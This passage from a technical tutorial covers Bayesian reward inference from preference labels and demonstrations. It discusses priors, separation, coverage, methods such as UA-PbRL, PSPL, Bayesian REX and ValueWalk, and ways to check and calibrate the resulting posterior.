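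The check also reveals problems with units. If one feature counts seconds and another counts rooms, giving their weights the same variance implies that one second could matter as much as one room. Dividing each feature by its typical difference across pairs fixes this. The scaling uses the stored trajectories to set the prior, which is legitimate as long as the trajectories themselves carry no information about θ, but it should not use the preference labels.

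Policies are worth simulating as well as answers. If the best policy breaks every vase in the house for half the values of θ drawn from the prior, the mean of the vase weight needs rechecking. Checks that compare the fitted model with the labels come after the update.

### When all the labels agree

Suppose the rater answers the same question ten times, always the same way, and the feature difference is 1. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, the likelihood is σ(θ)¹⁰, which keeps rising as θ grows. There is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. With a normal prior of variance v, the peak of the posterior is where the pull of the labels balances the pull of the prior:

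10 · (1 − σ(θ)) = θ / v

The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Starting prior | Most probable θ | Predicted preference at that θ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over all values | None (infinite) | 1 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| Uniform preference probability, Beta(1, 1) | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) | 3.04 | 0.95 |
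| Normal, variance 100 | 5.2 | 0.995 |

Ten labels are too few to distinguish confidently between a rater who is right 84% of the time and one who is right 99.5% of the time, so the choice between them depends largely on the prior. Comparing posterior peaks understates the difference between the priors. Under the normal prior with variance 100, the posterior mean is about 9.8, because nearly all large values of θ explain the labels equally well. More labels help, but slowly. After 100 unanimous labels, the peak under the variance-1 prior is only 3.36, with a predicted preference of 0.97.

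The same thing happens whenever some θ agrees with every label and strictly favours the chosen trajectory in at least one pair. The larger the number you multiply that θ by, the more probable the labels become. Statisticians call this separation, and it is common when there are many features and few labels. It occurs in the running example because C agrees with both labels. If θ can take any value, the posterior peaks at (0.40, 0.40) under a normal prior with variance 1 for each weight, and at (3.36, 3.36) with variance 100. The two weights are equal in both cases, so the best policy is the same, but the learner's confidence differs.

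When each item has its own strength, a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists only if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. An offline dataset in which every trajectory appears in a single pair cannot meet this condition. Sharing weights between trajectories makes the problem less severe, but only a proper prior solves it in general. Caron and Doucet's gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0 doesn't help, because the most probable strengths under it are the maximum-likelihood ones.

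### UA-PbRL and a prior built from the same labels

Separation is an extreme case of having too few comparisons. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more general problem that datasets compare some trajectories much less often than others. In one of its grid worlds, raters compared a tenth of the trajectory segments three times or fewer, and one segment 1,277 times. Maximum likelihood can give a trajectory a high reward after it wins only a couple of comparisons. The paper's algorithm, UA-PbRL (uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning), combines a Beta prior, a distribution over rewards and a cautious policy.

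The algorithm first shifts all the rewards so that the average trajectory has a reward of zero. The probability that a trajectory τ beats an average one is then σ(r(τ)), and the algorithm gives each trajectory's probability its own Beta(a, b) prior. In small problems, a is the number of times the trajectory won and b is the number of times it lost. In larger problems, a neural network predicts a and b from the trajectory, starting from Beta(1, 1). The more comparisons a trajectory has, the narrower its prior.

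Xu and colleagues call this an "informative prior", but it comes from the same labels that later enter the likelihood. Suppose a trajectory wins all ten of its comparisons with average opponents. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the most probable reward implies a winning probability of 11/12, or 0.92. If the learner first counts the ten wins to obtain Beta(11, 1) and then applies the likelihood of the same ten wins, the result is 21/22, or 0.95, the same as twenty real wins would give starting from Beta(1, 1). The counts also ignore the quality of the opponents, so beating a terrible trajectory counts as much as beating an excellent one.

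The double counting may not matter much for Xu and colleagues' purpose. Rarely compared trajectories remain more uncertain than frequently compared ones, and the cautious policy depends mainly on that ordering. It would matter if the result were used as an informed prior for later learning, because the prior would understate the uncertainty. A simple fix would be to fit the Beta prior on half of the labels and use only the other half in the likelihood.

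The reward model is a transformer that predicts a normal distribution for the reward at each step of a trajectory. To train it, the algorithm samples rewards, applies a fixed number of updates that move each trajectory's total reward towards the peak of the posterior, and refits the model to the results. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the posterior has a peak, these updates converge to it from any starting point, so with enough updates all the samples would agree. The remaining spread depends partly on when the algorithm stops, so it is better to treat it as a rough measure of relative confidence than as the posterior's true width. Xu and colleagues argue that the spread still reflects the posterior, because larger values of a and b reduce the influence of the labels on each update.

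UA-PbRL chooses a policy by estimating the distribution of total reward and maximising its conditional value at risk, here the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. An ordinary learner would maximise the average over all outcomes.

Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on tasks where a short route to the goal crosses a risky region with random disturbances. For two simulated robots, Ant and Swimmer, they generated 5,000 comparisons from known rewards. When two segments had nearly equal rewards, the simulated rater preferred the one that spent more time in the risky region, so the labels encouraged risk. Each figure below averages 100 test episodes for each of four random seeds:

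| Method | Ant: mean reward | Ant: mean of worst 10% | Ant: steps in risky region | Swimmer: mean reward | Swimmer: mean of worst 10% | Swimmer: steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum likelihood | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 333 |
| UA-PbRL with a uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252 |
| UA-PbRL without risk aversion | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
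| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

The second row is the most relevant to the choice of prior. Replacing the fitted Beta prior with a uniform one more than doubled the time the robots spent in the risky region and made the worst outcomes worse. The fitted prior therefore helped, despite the double counting. Caution also reduced reward. On Swimmer, the full algorithm had a lower mean reward than every other method Xu and colleagues tried. On Ant, making the policy still more cautious by optimising for the worst 5% reduced the risky steps to 19 but also lowered the mean reward to −2,084.

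The pattern was similar in three simulated mazes, where UA-PbRL had the fewest risky steps and the best worst-case rewards. In one maze it averaged 5 steps in the risky region, compared with 121 for standard maximum likelihood. But results varied a lot between seeds. In another maze its worst-case reward was −17 with a standard deviation of 59.

Four further tasks used stored labels from real people, with random penalties added for behaviour such as running too fast. UA-PbRL had the highest worst-case reward in all four and the highest mean in three. On one walking task its mean was 679, compared with 449 for standard maximum likelihood. These are the most encouraging results, but Xu and colleagues did not run the uniform-prior version on these tasks, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the prior.

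They also fine-tuned two language models on 10,000 safety comparisons and had GPT-4o judge the answers to 280 prompts. With Llama-3-8B, UA-PbRL beat the original model 65.7% of the time, compared with 59.3% for ordinary RLHF and 62.9% for another method that learns a distribution of rewards. With TinyLlama, UA-PbRL led the other distribution-learning method by 0.4 percentage points, or about one prompt. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

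A bigger doubt is whether rare trajectories are also dangerous in other datasets. In the simulated tasks, random disturbances made the risky trajectories more varied, so each appeared in fewer comparisons, and avoiding uncertain rewards was a good way to avoid danger. In other datasets, the rare trajectories may be the best ones. If only a few stored trajectories water every plant in the house, a learner that avoids uncertain rewards will tend to leave plants unwatered.

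### Directions that the comparisons never cover

A label provides information about θ only along its feature difference x. Suppose all the robot's stored pairs differ only in the number of rooms cleaned. With a standard normal prior and a rater who knows θ, 1,000 labels might reduce the variance of the room weight to about 0.004. The variance of the plant weight would stay at exactly 1, no matter how many of these labels the robot had.

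The uncovered direction can be a combination of features. If the robot always cleans one more room and waters one more plant in the same trajectory, every x is a multiple of (1, 1). The labels then determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them, so even unlimited labels only reduce the variance of each weight from 1 to 0.5. A correlated prior can reduce the variance in uncovered directions, but the correlation limits how much. If the plant weight has a prior correlation of 0.8 with the room weight, learning the room weight perfectly reduces the variance of the plant weight to 0.36. That reduction depends entirely on the assumed correlation, which can't be tested with the labels.

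Some uncovered directions are harmless. Adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory changes neither the preferences nor the learner's decisions (Ren and Xie, 2026, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*). The harmful directions involve features that never vary in the comparisons but would vary between the policies the learner can choose. If no stored trajectory breaks a vase and the prior mean for broken vases is zero, a learner that maximises expected reward will break a vase to save a little effort.

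Ren and Xie make the requirement more precise with a coverage coefficient, C. For each step, they divide how often the best policy takes each action in each state by how often the behaviour policy does, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy waters the plants at a given step in 20% of episodes, and this happens in 2% of the stored trajectories, C is at least 10. If it never happens in the stored trajectories, C is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee.

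For n comparisons between trajectories of H steps, their algorithm's expected loss of reward is at most of the order of

H² √(C / n)

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the preference model. The best policy is the only one that needs good coverage, so the dataset doesn't have to include every possible mistake. The algorithm can do without such examples because it is pessimistic about whatever the data leave uncertain. A Bayesian learner that maximises expected reward has no such safeguard unless its prior supplies one.

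The bound implies that a tenfold increase in C requires ten times as many comparisons, and that doubling the episode length requires sixteen times as many for the same total loss. Ren and Xie prove that this dependence on length is unavoidable when each trajectory has a single numerical score instead of a comparison. Their proof uses a problem with predictable transitions and a C of at most 2, where the only difficulty is that one score has to account for many steps. They don't prove a matching limit for comparisons. The constants may also be large for long episodes, because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat when the gap in reward is big, so comparisons give little information about the size of the gap.

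Coverage by individual trajectories doesn't guarantee coverage by comparisons. If the two trajectories in each pair break the same number of vases, the comparisons give no information about the penalty for breaking one, however many broken vases the data contains. Ren and Xie avoid this by assuming that both trajectories in a pair are independent draws from the behaviour policy. Curated datasets often match the trajectories in a pair, so it helps to compute the feature differences and look for directions in which they are all close to zero. With a linear reward, the data doesn't have to cover every state. For example, if all rooms share one weight, the robot doesn't have to visit each room in the stored data.

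Good coverage also does not help if the reward is not a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, with a numerical outcome for each trajectory. When tasks have 20 steps, any learner with fewer than about 262,000 trajectories has an expected loss of at least one eighth on some problems, even though C is at most 2. This trajectory threshold doubles with each additional step.

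### When the prior must supply what nobody demonstrated

Vuorio and colleagues study a case where good data leave a gap by their nature. In their example, a treasure is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. Finding the treasure is worth 10, meeting the tiger costs 100, and listening at the doors costs 1. The expert can see where the tiger is, so it always opens the right door and never listens. The learner cannot see the tiger. If it imitates the expert's choices, which look evenly split between the doors, its expected reward is (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. If it listens first and hears perfectly, it gets 9. (These figures ignore discounting.)

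This difference between what the expert and the learner can observe creates what Vuorio and colleagues call an imitation gap. The demonstrations show that the treasure is good and the tiger is bad, but they provide no information about the penalty for listening, and more demonstrations from the same expert would not either. Listening once is better than guessing if the penalty is less than 55, so a learner that estimates the penalty at 1 should listen and one that estimates it at 60 should guess.

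The BIG (Bayesian solution to the Imitation Gap) method has three stages. First, it updates a normal prior over reward weights on the demonstrations, assuming that the expert chooses actions by softmax and that the expert's view of the situation may differ from the learner's. Second, it rescales the inferred rewards to a fixed range and adds a separate prior for the reward of exploratory actions such as listening, with that reward expressed as a fraction k of the largest possible reward. Third, the learner computes the policy with the highest expected reward under both the inferred rewards and its uncertainty about the environment.

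Vuorio and colleagues ran the tiger problem with several uniform priors on k. As the mean of k rose towards 1, the agent listened more and found the treasure more often. At a mean of 1, it listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger grid world, a middle range of values led to about as much listening as a hand-written reward, while values outside that range led to too much or too little. A version without the exploration prior initially picked a door at random. Because the agent behaved optimally for whichever prior it received, it reliably behaved badly when the prior was poorly chosen.

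The method therefore leaves the problem to whoever writes the prior. Vuorio and colleagues told the algorithm which states were safe for exploration and gave it a perfect model for inferring the hidden situation, both of which would be hard to supply in a large real task. They suggest looking for safe states in the behaviour of other agents in the same environment, but leave the design of particular priors to practitioners.

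Preferences could close this gap where demonstrations cannot, because a rater can judge behaviour that no expert would need to use. If the agent finds the treasure in two trajectories but listens once in one and twice in the other, comparing them isolates the penalty for listening. An offline dataset might already contain such a pair, and the feature differences will show whether it does.

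## Computing the informed prior and checking it

Computing the informed prior in the running example took only a few multiplications because θ had three possible values. With a normal starting prior, θ can take any value and the update has no exact formula.

### Why there is no simple formula

If the rater gave numerical scores with normally distributed errors, the log prior and log likelihood would both be quadratic in θ. Their sum would be quadratic too, so the posterior would be normal, like the prior. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate to the likelihood.

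A Bradley-Terry label instead contributes −ln(1 + e^(−β θ·x)), which is not quadratic, so the posterior stops being normal after one label. Each further label adds another factor that does not merge with the rest. Turning the product into probabilities requires dividing it by its integral over all θ, and that integral has no general formula. But we can easily calculate the product at any single θ, and all the methods below rely on this.

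### Grids and the Laplace approximation

The most direct method is to calculate prior times likelihood at evenly spaced values of θ and divide each product by the sum of them all. With one or two weights, this is fast and practically exact. With ten weights and 100 values for each, it takes 10²⁰ evaluations. A grid can also miss a narrow peak or cut off a wide tail, so it is mainly useful for testing other methods on small problems.

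The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, θ̂, and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. Its covariance V satisfies

V⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + β² Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙxₙᵀ

where Σ₀ is the covariance of the starting prior and pₙ = σ(β θ̂·xₙ). Newton's method usually finds the peak in a few steps, each taking roughly Nd² + d³ operations for N labels and d weights.

The approximation works well if the posterior is roughly symmetrical. For the rater who gave ten identical answers to one question, with β = 1, it works under a narrow prior and fails under a wide one:

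| Prior variance | Method | Mean of θ | Standard deviation | Probability that θ is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 1.71 | 0.66 | 0.2% |
| 1 | Laplace | 1.63 | 0.65 | 0.6% |
| 100 | Exact | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.002% |
| 100 | Laplace | 5.2 | 4.0 | 10% |

With the wide prior, the exact posterior falls steeply on the left, where θ contradicts the labels, and slowly on the right. A normal distribution is symmetric and cannot match this shape, so the normal approximation gives a 10% chance that all ten of the rater's answers were wrong.

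### Sampling from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long list of θ values whose frequencies match the posterior. The simplest version, Metropolis-Hastings, repeats three steps:

1. Propose a random jump from the current θ to a new one.
2. Divide the new prior times likelihood by the old, which cancels the unknown integral.
3. Accept the jump if the ratio is above one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay put and record the current θ again.

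In the running example with a standard normal prior on each weight, a proposed jump from A = (1, 0) to C = (1, 1) has a ratio of 1.37, so the chain always accepts it. It accepts the reverse jump with probability 0.73.

The size of the jumps is hard to get right. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that large jumps are often rejected and small ones produce nearly identical samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log posterior to propose distant values that are still plausible. On a small grid world, they collected 1,000 samples with this method but a million with random jumps, because the random-jump samples were much more correlated.

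A chain can look stable without having explored the whole posterior, so the standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and calculate R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. R-hat should be very close to one, and Bajgar and colleagues obtained 1.01 or less for every reward.

Polya-Gamma sampling, which Polson, Scott and Windle introduced in 2013, needs no jump size. It gives each label an auxiliary random number ωₙ, chosen so that the posterior of θ is exactly normal once the ωs are known. The sampler alternates between two draws:

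1. For each label, draw ωₙ from a Polya-Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and β θ·xₙ.
2. Draw θ from a normal distribution with covariance V and mean m, where V⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + β² Σₙ ωₙxₙxₙᵀ and m = V(Σ₀⁻¹μ₀ + (β/2) Σₙ xₙ).

Here μ₀ is the mean of the starting prior. If β and λ are known, the method also works for a mistaken rater, because θ and the rater's estimate ϑ have a joint normal prior. Each round takes about as much computation as a Newton step plus one random draw per label. The sampler can move slowly when nearly all the labels agree and the prior is wide. It does not apply to demonstration likelihoods.

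### Variational inference and ensembles

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. We choose a convenient family of distributions, such as normals, and find the member q that maximises

E_q[ln Pr(D₀ | θ)] − KL(q ‖ ν₀)

The first term favours values of θ that explain the labels, and the second penalises distance from the starting prior. This quantity is the evidence lower bound, and maximising it over the family minimises the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

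Variational inference can handle large models, but the posterior it gives is often too narrow, especially if q treats the weights as independent. In the running example, the Laplace approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.56 and the two weights a correlation of 0.44. The best approximation with independent normals gives each weight a variance of 0.45. It lowers the variance of the sum of the weights from 1.61 to 0.91 but raises the variance of their difference from 0.63 to 0.91. A robot choosing between a room and a plant would therefore be too uncertain about which matters more.

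An ensemble is several reward models trained separately, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. It requires one full fit per model. Different random starting weights may be enough to make neural networks disagree. But for a linear reward with a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, so every fit to the same data reaches the same θ and the measured uncertainty is zero. The fits have to differ in their data or their priors, as they do in PSPL's practical algorithm.

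### Why preferences are cheap to evaluate

The learner can evaluate a preference likelihood just by adding up the rewards of trajectories it already has. But a demonstration likelihood depends on Q, so the learner has to solve a planning problem for each candidate θ, and a sampler may try thousands of candidates.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) measured the difference on Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), first trains a neural network to turn each screen into 64 features, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. It adds up each trajectory's features once and stores the totals, so testing a new θ takes only about 64 multiplications per trajectory, regardless of its length.

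With 66 preference labels, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card to draw a single sample, because it trains a game-playing agent for each proposed reward.

The speed comes partly from ignoring uncertainty about the features. The network's ranking loss also uses the preferences that later update θ, so the labels influence the result twice. The 12 demonstrations in the experiments form 66 pairs. If the labels for these pairs come from a single ranking, treating them as 66 independent answers exaggerates the evidence, as it did for the owner's ranking of three trajectories.

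Agents trained on the posterior mean reward nevertheless beat the best demonstration in all five games. On Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on the posterior mean scored 488, while one trained on the most probable reward scored 135. The most probable reward can therefore be a poor summary of the posterior.

Brown and colleagues also compared demonstrations with preferences in small grid worlds, where planning takes little compute. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, but Bayesian REX always did significantly better when the demonstrations were ranked but imperfect. Preferences are therefore the obvious choice when planning takes a lot of compute or the demonstrators are mediocre, but a few excellent demonstrations can justify the extra computation.

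### Making demonstrations cheaper

Bajgar and colleagues avoid repeated planning by working backwards. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes the long-run values Q instead of the rewards, then calculates the rewards that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Suppose the robot is three moves from its charger and there is no discounting (γ = 1). If moving towards the charger has a long-run value of 7 and the best value from the next position is 8, the move itself must have a reward of 7 − 8 = −1. This subtraction is far easier than finding the best plan for a given reward. ValueWalk uses the long-run values (Q) for the demonstration likelihood and the rewards (R) for the prior, with a correction for the change of variables.

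They compared it with PolicyWalk, the original sampler by Ramachandran and Amir, in grid worlds of three sizes. The table gives the seconds needed for one effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

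With 144 states, better proposals made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards was another 24 times faster. In the smallest world, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk showed no statistically significant difference, so the faster method did not lose accuracy there.

AVRIL, a variational method, was less accurate. It learns a single estimate of Q rather than a distribution, and its posteriors for some rewards were much too narrow. The true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely improbable under its posterior. On three standard control tasks, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach near-expert performance. Its predictions of held-out expert actions improved as it received more data, while AVRIL's improved consistently on only one task. However, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, and AVRIL took one to five minutes.

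Kernel-density methods avoid planning by borrowing from other tasks. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner has demonstrations from several training tasks with known rewards. To estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward, the method looks at what experts did in similar situations when pursuing similar rewards:

Pr(s, a | R) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ(R) · K(distance from (s, a) to (sⱼ, aⱼ))

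The weights wⱼ(R) add up to one and are largest for training rewards close to R. K is a kernel, a function whose value shrinks as the distance grows.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour as well as the true reward, provided that both datasets grow without limit and the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards. Their experiments used only two to four training rewards, so the theorem offers little assurance about those results. On a five-by-five grid with a separate reward for each of the 25 states, the method found the goal but got the rewards of some other states wrong. It did better on a ten-by-ten grid where the reward depended on only two features, recovering the sign and relative size of both weights.

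In a simulated sepsis treatment task, each patient's state and treatment were compressed into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, the inferred rewards led to policies about as good as AVRIL's or better. The approach would suit a company that already knows what many households want, but it needs a collection of solved tasks, which few preference datasets include.

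### PSPL's bootstrapped samples

Agnihotri and colleagues approximate the posterior by solving many slightly different optimisation problems. The loss function has three parts:

- **Offline labels:** −Σₙ ln σ(β ϑ·xₙ), with no term for how the trajectories arose, since they treat it as constant.
- **Online data:** the same expression for new labels, minus the log probability of the observed transitions.
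- **Priors:** (λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ‖² + ½(θ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(θ − μ₀), plus a penalty from the prior on the transition probabilities.

Minimising the sum gives the most probable θ, ϑ and transition probabilities. To get a rough posterior sample instead, the algorithm perturbs the loss first:

1. Keep each offline label with probability 0.6 and delete it otherwise.
2. Keep each online pair, including its transitions, with probability 0.75.
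3. Draw θ′ from N(μ₀, Σ₀) and ϑ′ from N(μ₀, I/λ²), and change the prior terms for θ and ϑ to (λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ + ϑ′‖² + ½(θ − μ₀ − θ′)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(θ − μ₀ − θ′).
4. Minimise the perturbed loss and treat the answer as one sample.

Each new sample needs fresh random draws. Before the online phase, the online part is empty, so the samples approximate the informed prior.

In the running example, suppose the rater knows θ and each weight has a standard normal prior. The algorithm keeps both labels with probability 0.36, and without the prior perturbation the minimiser is then (0.40, 0.40). It keeps only label 1 with probability 0.24, which gives (0.47, −0.24), and only label 2 with the same probability, which gives (−0.24, 0.47). It deletes both with probability 0.16, which gives (0, 0). The prior perturbation spreads these four points into a cloud.

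With no labels, the minimiser is θ = μ₀ + θ′ and ϑ = θ + ϑ′. If μ₀ = 0, these are exact samples from the prior. For any other mean, the published formula adds μ₀ more than once. A prior mean of −2 for the weight on broken vases would produce samples of θ centred at −4 and of ϑ centred at −6. Drawing θ′ and ϑ′ from zero-mean distributions fixes this.

Deleting labels also reduces the data's weight relative to the prior. Averaged over the random deletions, the offline part of the loss is 0.6 times its full value, while the prior's average pull on θ is unchanged. A thousand labels therefore count as about 600, much as in a power prior with a = 0.6. In the one-direction calculation used earlier for rater errors, 16 labels should move the estimate 80% of the way from the prior mean to the value that best fits the labels, but with deletion they move it 71% of the way on average.

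We might expect weaker data to leave the learner more uncertain, but the samples are actually too close together. Their spread depends on how much the deletions vary from one sample to the next, and keeping 60% or 75% of the labels does not vary the dataset enough. The same rough calculation gives these variances for θ:

| Labels | Exact posterior | Each kept with probability 0.6 | Each kept with probability 0.75 |
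|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0027 | 0.0013 |

Random weights with a mean and variance of one would correct both errors in this calculation. For example, we could count each label either twice or not at all, with equal probability. Agnihotri and colleagues chose 0.6 and 0.75 because those values performed best, and narrow samples may help to find a good policy quickly. But weights with a mean and variance of one are a better default for anyone who wants the samples to represent uncertainty.

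### Variational methods for language models

Language models have far too many parameters for a grid or a standard sampler. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) adapt AVRIL to text in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method, AVA, takes a partly written answer and outputs a mean and standard deviation for the reward at that point. Training makes the words of preferred answers more probable and those of rejected answers less probable, while keeping each reward distribution close to a standard normal prior and consistent with the model's long-run values. Another term pushes the final expected reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

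They tested how often the preferred answer received the higher reward, using two small language models and three preference datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-2, Bradley-Terry | GPT-2, AVA | BART, Bradley-Terry | BART, AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.0% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness | 69.4% | 72.4% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Summaries | 59.3% | 61.8% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

AVA scored higher every time, by 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, it scored 59.8, compared with 55.9 for Bradley-Terry. For BART on helpfulness, removing the prior and the consistency term together lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 65.4%. Removing any of the other components also lowered it below 70%, so the gain can't be credited to the Bayesian part alone. The advantage almost disappeared when Cai and colleagues used the rewards to tune a larger model for harmlessness.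 AVA won 9.2% of comparisons with Bradley-Terry, lost 9.1% and tied the rest.

These results are weak evidence of whether AVA's uncertainty is right, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher mean reward. AVA also gives each piece of text its own reward distribution, as UA-PbRL does for each step of a trajectory. An informed prior needs uncertainty about weights that all trajectories share, so that a new label for one answer also changes beliefs about similar answers. A practical compromise is to freeze a trained reward model, use its last layer as the features φ, and apply the Laplace approximation or MCMC to the final weights, as in Bayesian REX.

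### Testing predictions on held-out pairs

The easiest check is to set aside some labelled pairs before fitting, then predict their labels. The prediction for a pair is the average of σ(β ϑ·x) over the posterior samples. If several labels concern the same trajectory, or one rater repeated an answer, those labels should all go into the same part of the split. Otherwise, the predictions can be accurate just because the model was fitted to closely related labels.

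The model's calibration needs checking as well as its accuracy, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but turns an 80% prediction into one of 99.9999%. Calibration compares the predicted probabilities with how often the rater actually prefers each trajectory. If the model gives the first trajectory an 80% chance in each of 200 held-out pairs, the rater should prefer it in about 160 of them, and anything from 149 to 171 is consistent with chance variation. Cross-entropy loss on the held-out labels is a useful single score because it penalises both wrong and overconfident predictions.

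Predicting a rater's held-out labels well does not guarantee a good estimate of θ, because those labels reflect the rater's misconceptions. Labels from a more knowledgeable rater would make a better test set.

Held-out pairs also resemble the pairs used for fitting, whereas a new policy may do something that no stored trajectory does. Brown and colleagues tried a policy that never pressed a button in Beam Rider, a shooting game. It survived until the emulator stopped and its true score was zero, but its mean predicted reward was 102.5, nearly twice that of the best partly trained agent. The posterior did indicate a risk, since the 5th percentile of the policy's predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the agent.

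But the warning was less reliable in Breakout, where players break bricks with a ball. A policy that never released the ball scored zero but had a higher 5th percentile than the weakest agent. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, far above every partly trained agent, but had a 5th percentile of −370. After the researchers ranked one trajectory from each of these policies and repeated the inference, the inactive policy's 5th percentile fell to −13.5 and the good policy's rose to 289. Predicting rewards for a few deliberately odd policies is therefore an easy way to decide which comparisons to collect next.

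### Changing the prior and simulating labels

The starting prior is partly a judgement, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors, such as those half and twice as wide, mainly to check whether the best policy changes. With MCMC samples, we can often avoid refitting by weighting each sample by the new prior density divided by the old. If a few samples receive most of the weight, the priors differ too much for reweighting and a new fit is necessary.

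It also helps to compare the posterior variance of each weight, or combination of weights, with its prior variance. If the two are nearly equal, the labels provided almost no information about that weight, and any conclusion about it comes from the prior.

To test the computation itself, we can generate labels from a known θ and try to recover it:

1. Draw θ from the starting prior, then draw the rater's ϑ around it.
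2. Simulate a label for each pair in the real dataset.
3. Compute the informed prior from the simulated labels and record whether its 90% interval for each weight contains the true value.
4. Repeat with new draws.

In 200 runs, about 180 of the 90% intervals for a given weight should contain the true value, and fewer than about 170 would suggest that the posterior is too narrow. In the rough calculation for PSPL's bootstrap with 100 labels, the intervals would contain the true value about 83% of the time when the algorithm keeps each label with probability 0.6, and about 69% of the time when that probability is 0.75. The test has to draw θ from the prior, because even an exact posterior need not have 90% coverage for every individual θ.

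The simulated rater behaves exactly as the model assumes, so passing this test is evidence that the code and the approximation work, but not that real people follow Bradley-Terry. Repeating the test with a simulated rater that violates an assumption, for example one whose λ is lower than the learner believes, gives some idea of how much a wrong assumption would matter.

### Counting the offline data once

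When new labels arrive, the learner can either update the informed prior on the new labels alone or start again from ν₀ with all the data. Updating the informed prior on the old labels as well counts them twice. PSPL's loss avoids this by using ν₀ in the prior term and including the offline labels once. Replacing ν₀ with the informed prior in that term would introduce the error unless the offline labels were also removed from the loss.

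The running example shows how to detect double counting. After pair 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.468, 0.143 and 0.389. Updating on pair 2 should give 0.235, 0.235 and 0.530, the same as using both labels at once. If the program counts label 1 again during this update, it gives 0.315, 0.096 and 0.589, making A about three times as probable as B although the two labels support them equally.

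In a real dataset, we can split the offline labels in half, update on one half and then the other, and compare the result with a single fit to all the labels. Small differences are normal if the intermediate posterior is approximate. If the same rater supplied both halves, the intermediate posterior has to include ϑ as well as θ, or the two results will differ even when the code is correct. A simpler test is to run the update with no new labels. The belief should stay the same, and if it narrows, the program is counting the old data again.

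## Using the informed prior to collect new preferences and choose a policy

Once the learner has an informed prior ν₁ that passes its checks, it can run new trajectories and ask the rater about them. PSPL does this one episode at a time and collects one new answer per episode.

### One round of PSPL

In each online episode, the algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues takes five steps:

1. Draw two reward parameters from the current belief about θ, and two sets of transition probabilities from the current belief about the environment.
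2. Match each reward parameter with one set of transition probabilities and plan the best policy for each combination.
3. Run each policy for one episode.
4. Ask the rater which of the two trajectories is better.
5. Update the belief about the reward on the answer, and the belief about the environment on the transitions in both trajectories.

The learner represents its belief about the environment as a Dirichlet distribution, which it updates by counting outcomes. If the robot starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary spill, then waters plants successfully in eight of ten attempts, its average estimate of the success rate is 9/12, or 0.75. A single draw from the distribution might be 0.6 or 0.9, so the two policies can differ just because they use different draws.

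In the running example, the informed prior gives A (rooms only) and B (plants only) a probability of 0.235 each, and C (both equally) 0.530. Suppose that the robot has time to clean three rooms, water three plants, or do two of each, and that every attempt succeeds. If it draws A and C, it plans to clean three rooms in one episode and to do two of each in the other. With β = 1 and an owner who knows θ, the answer changes the robot's beliefs as follows:

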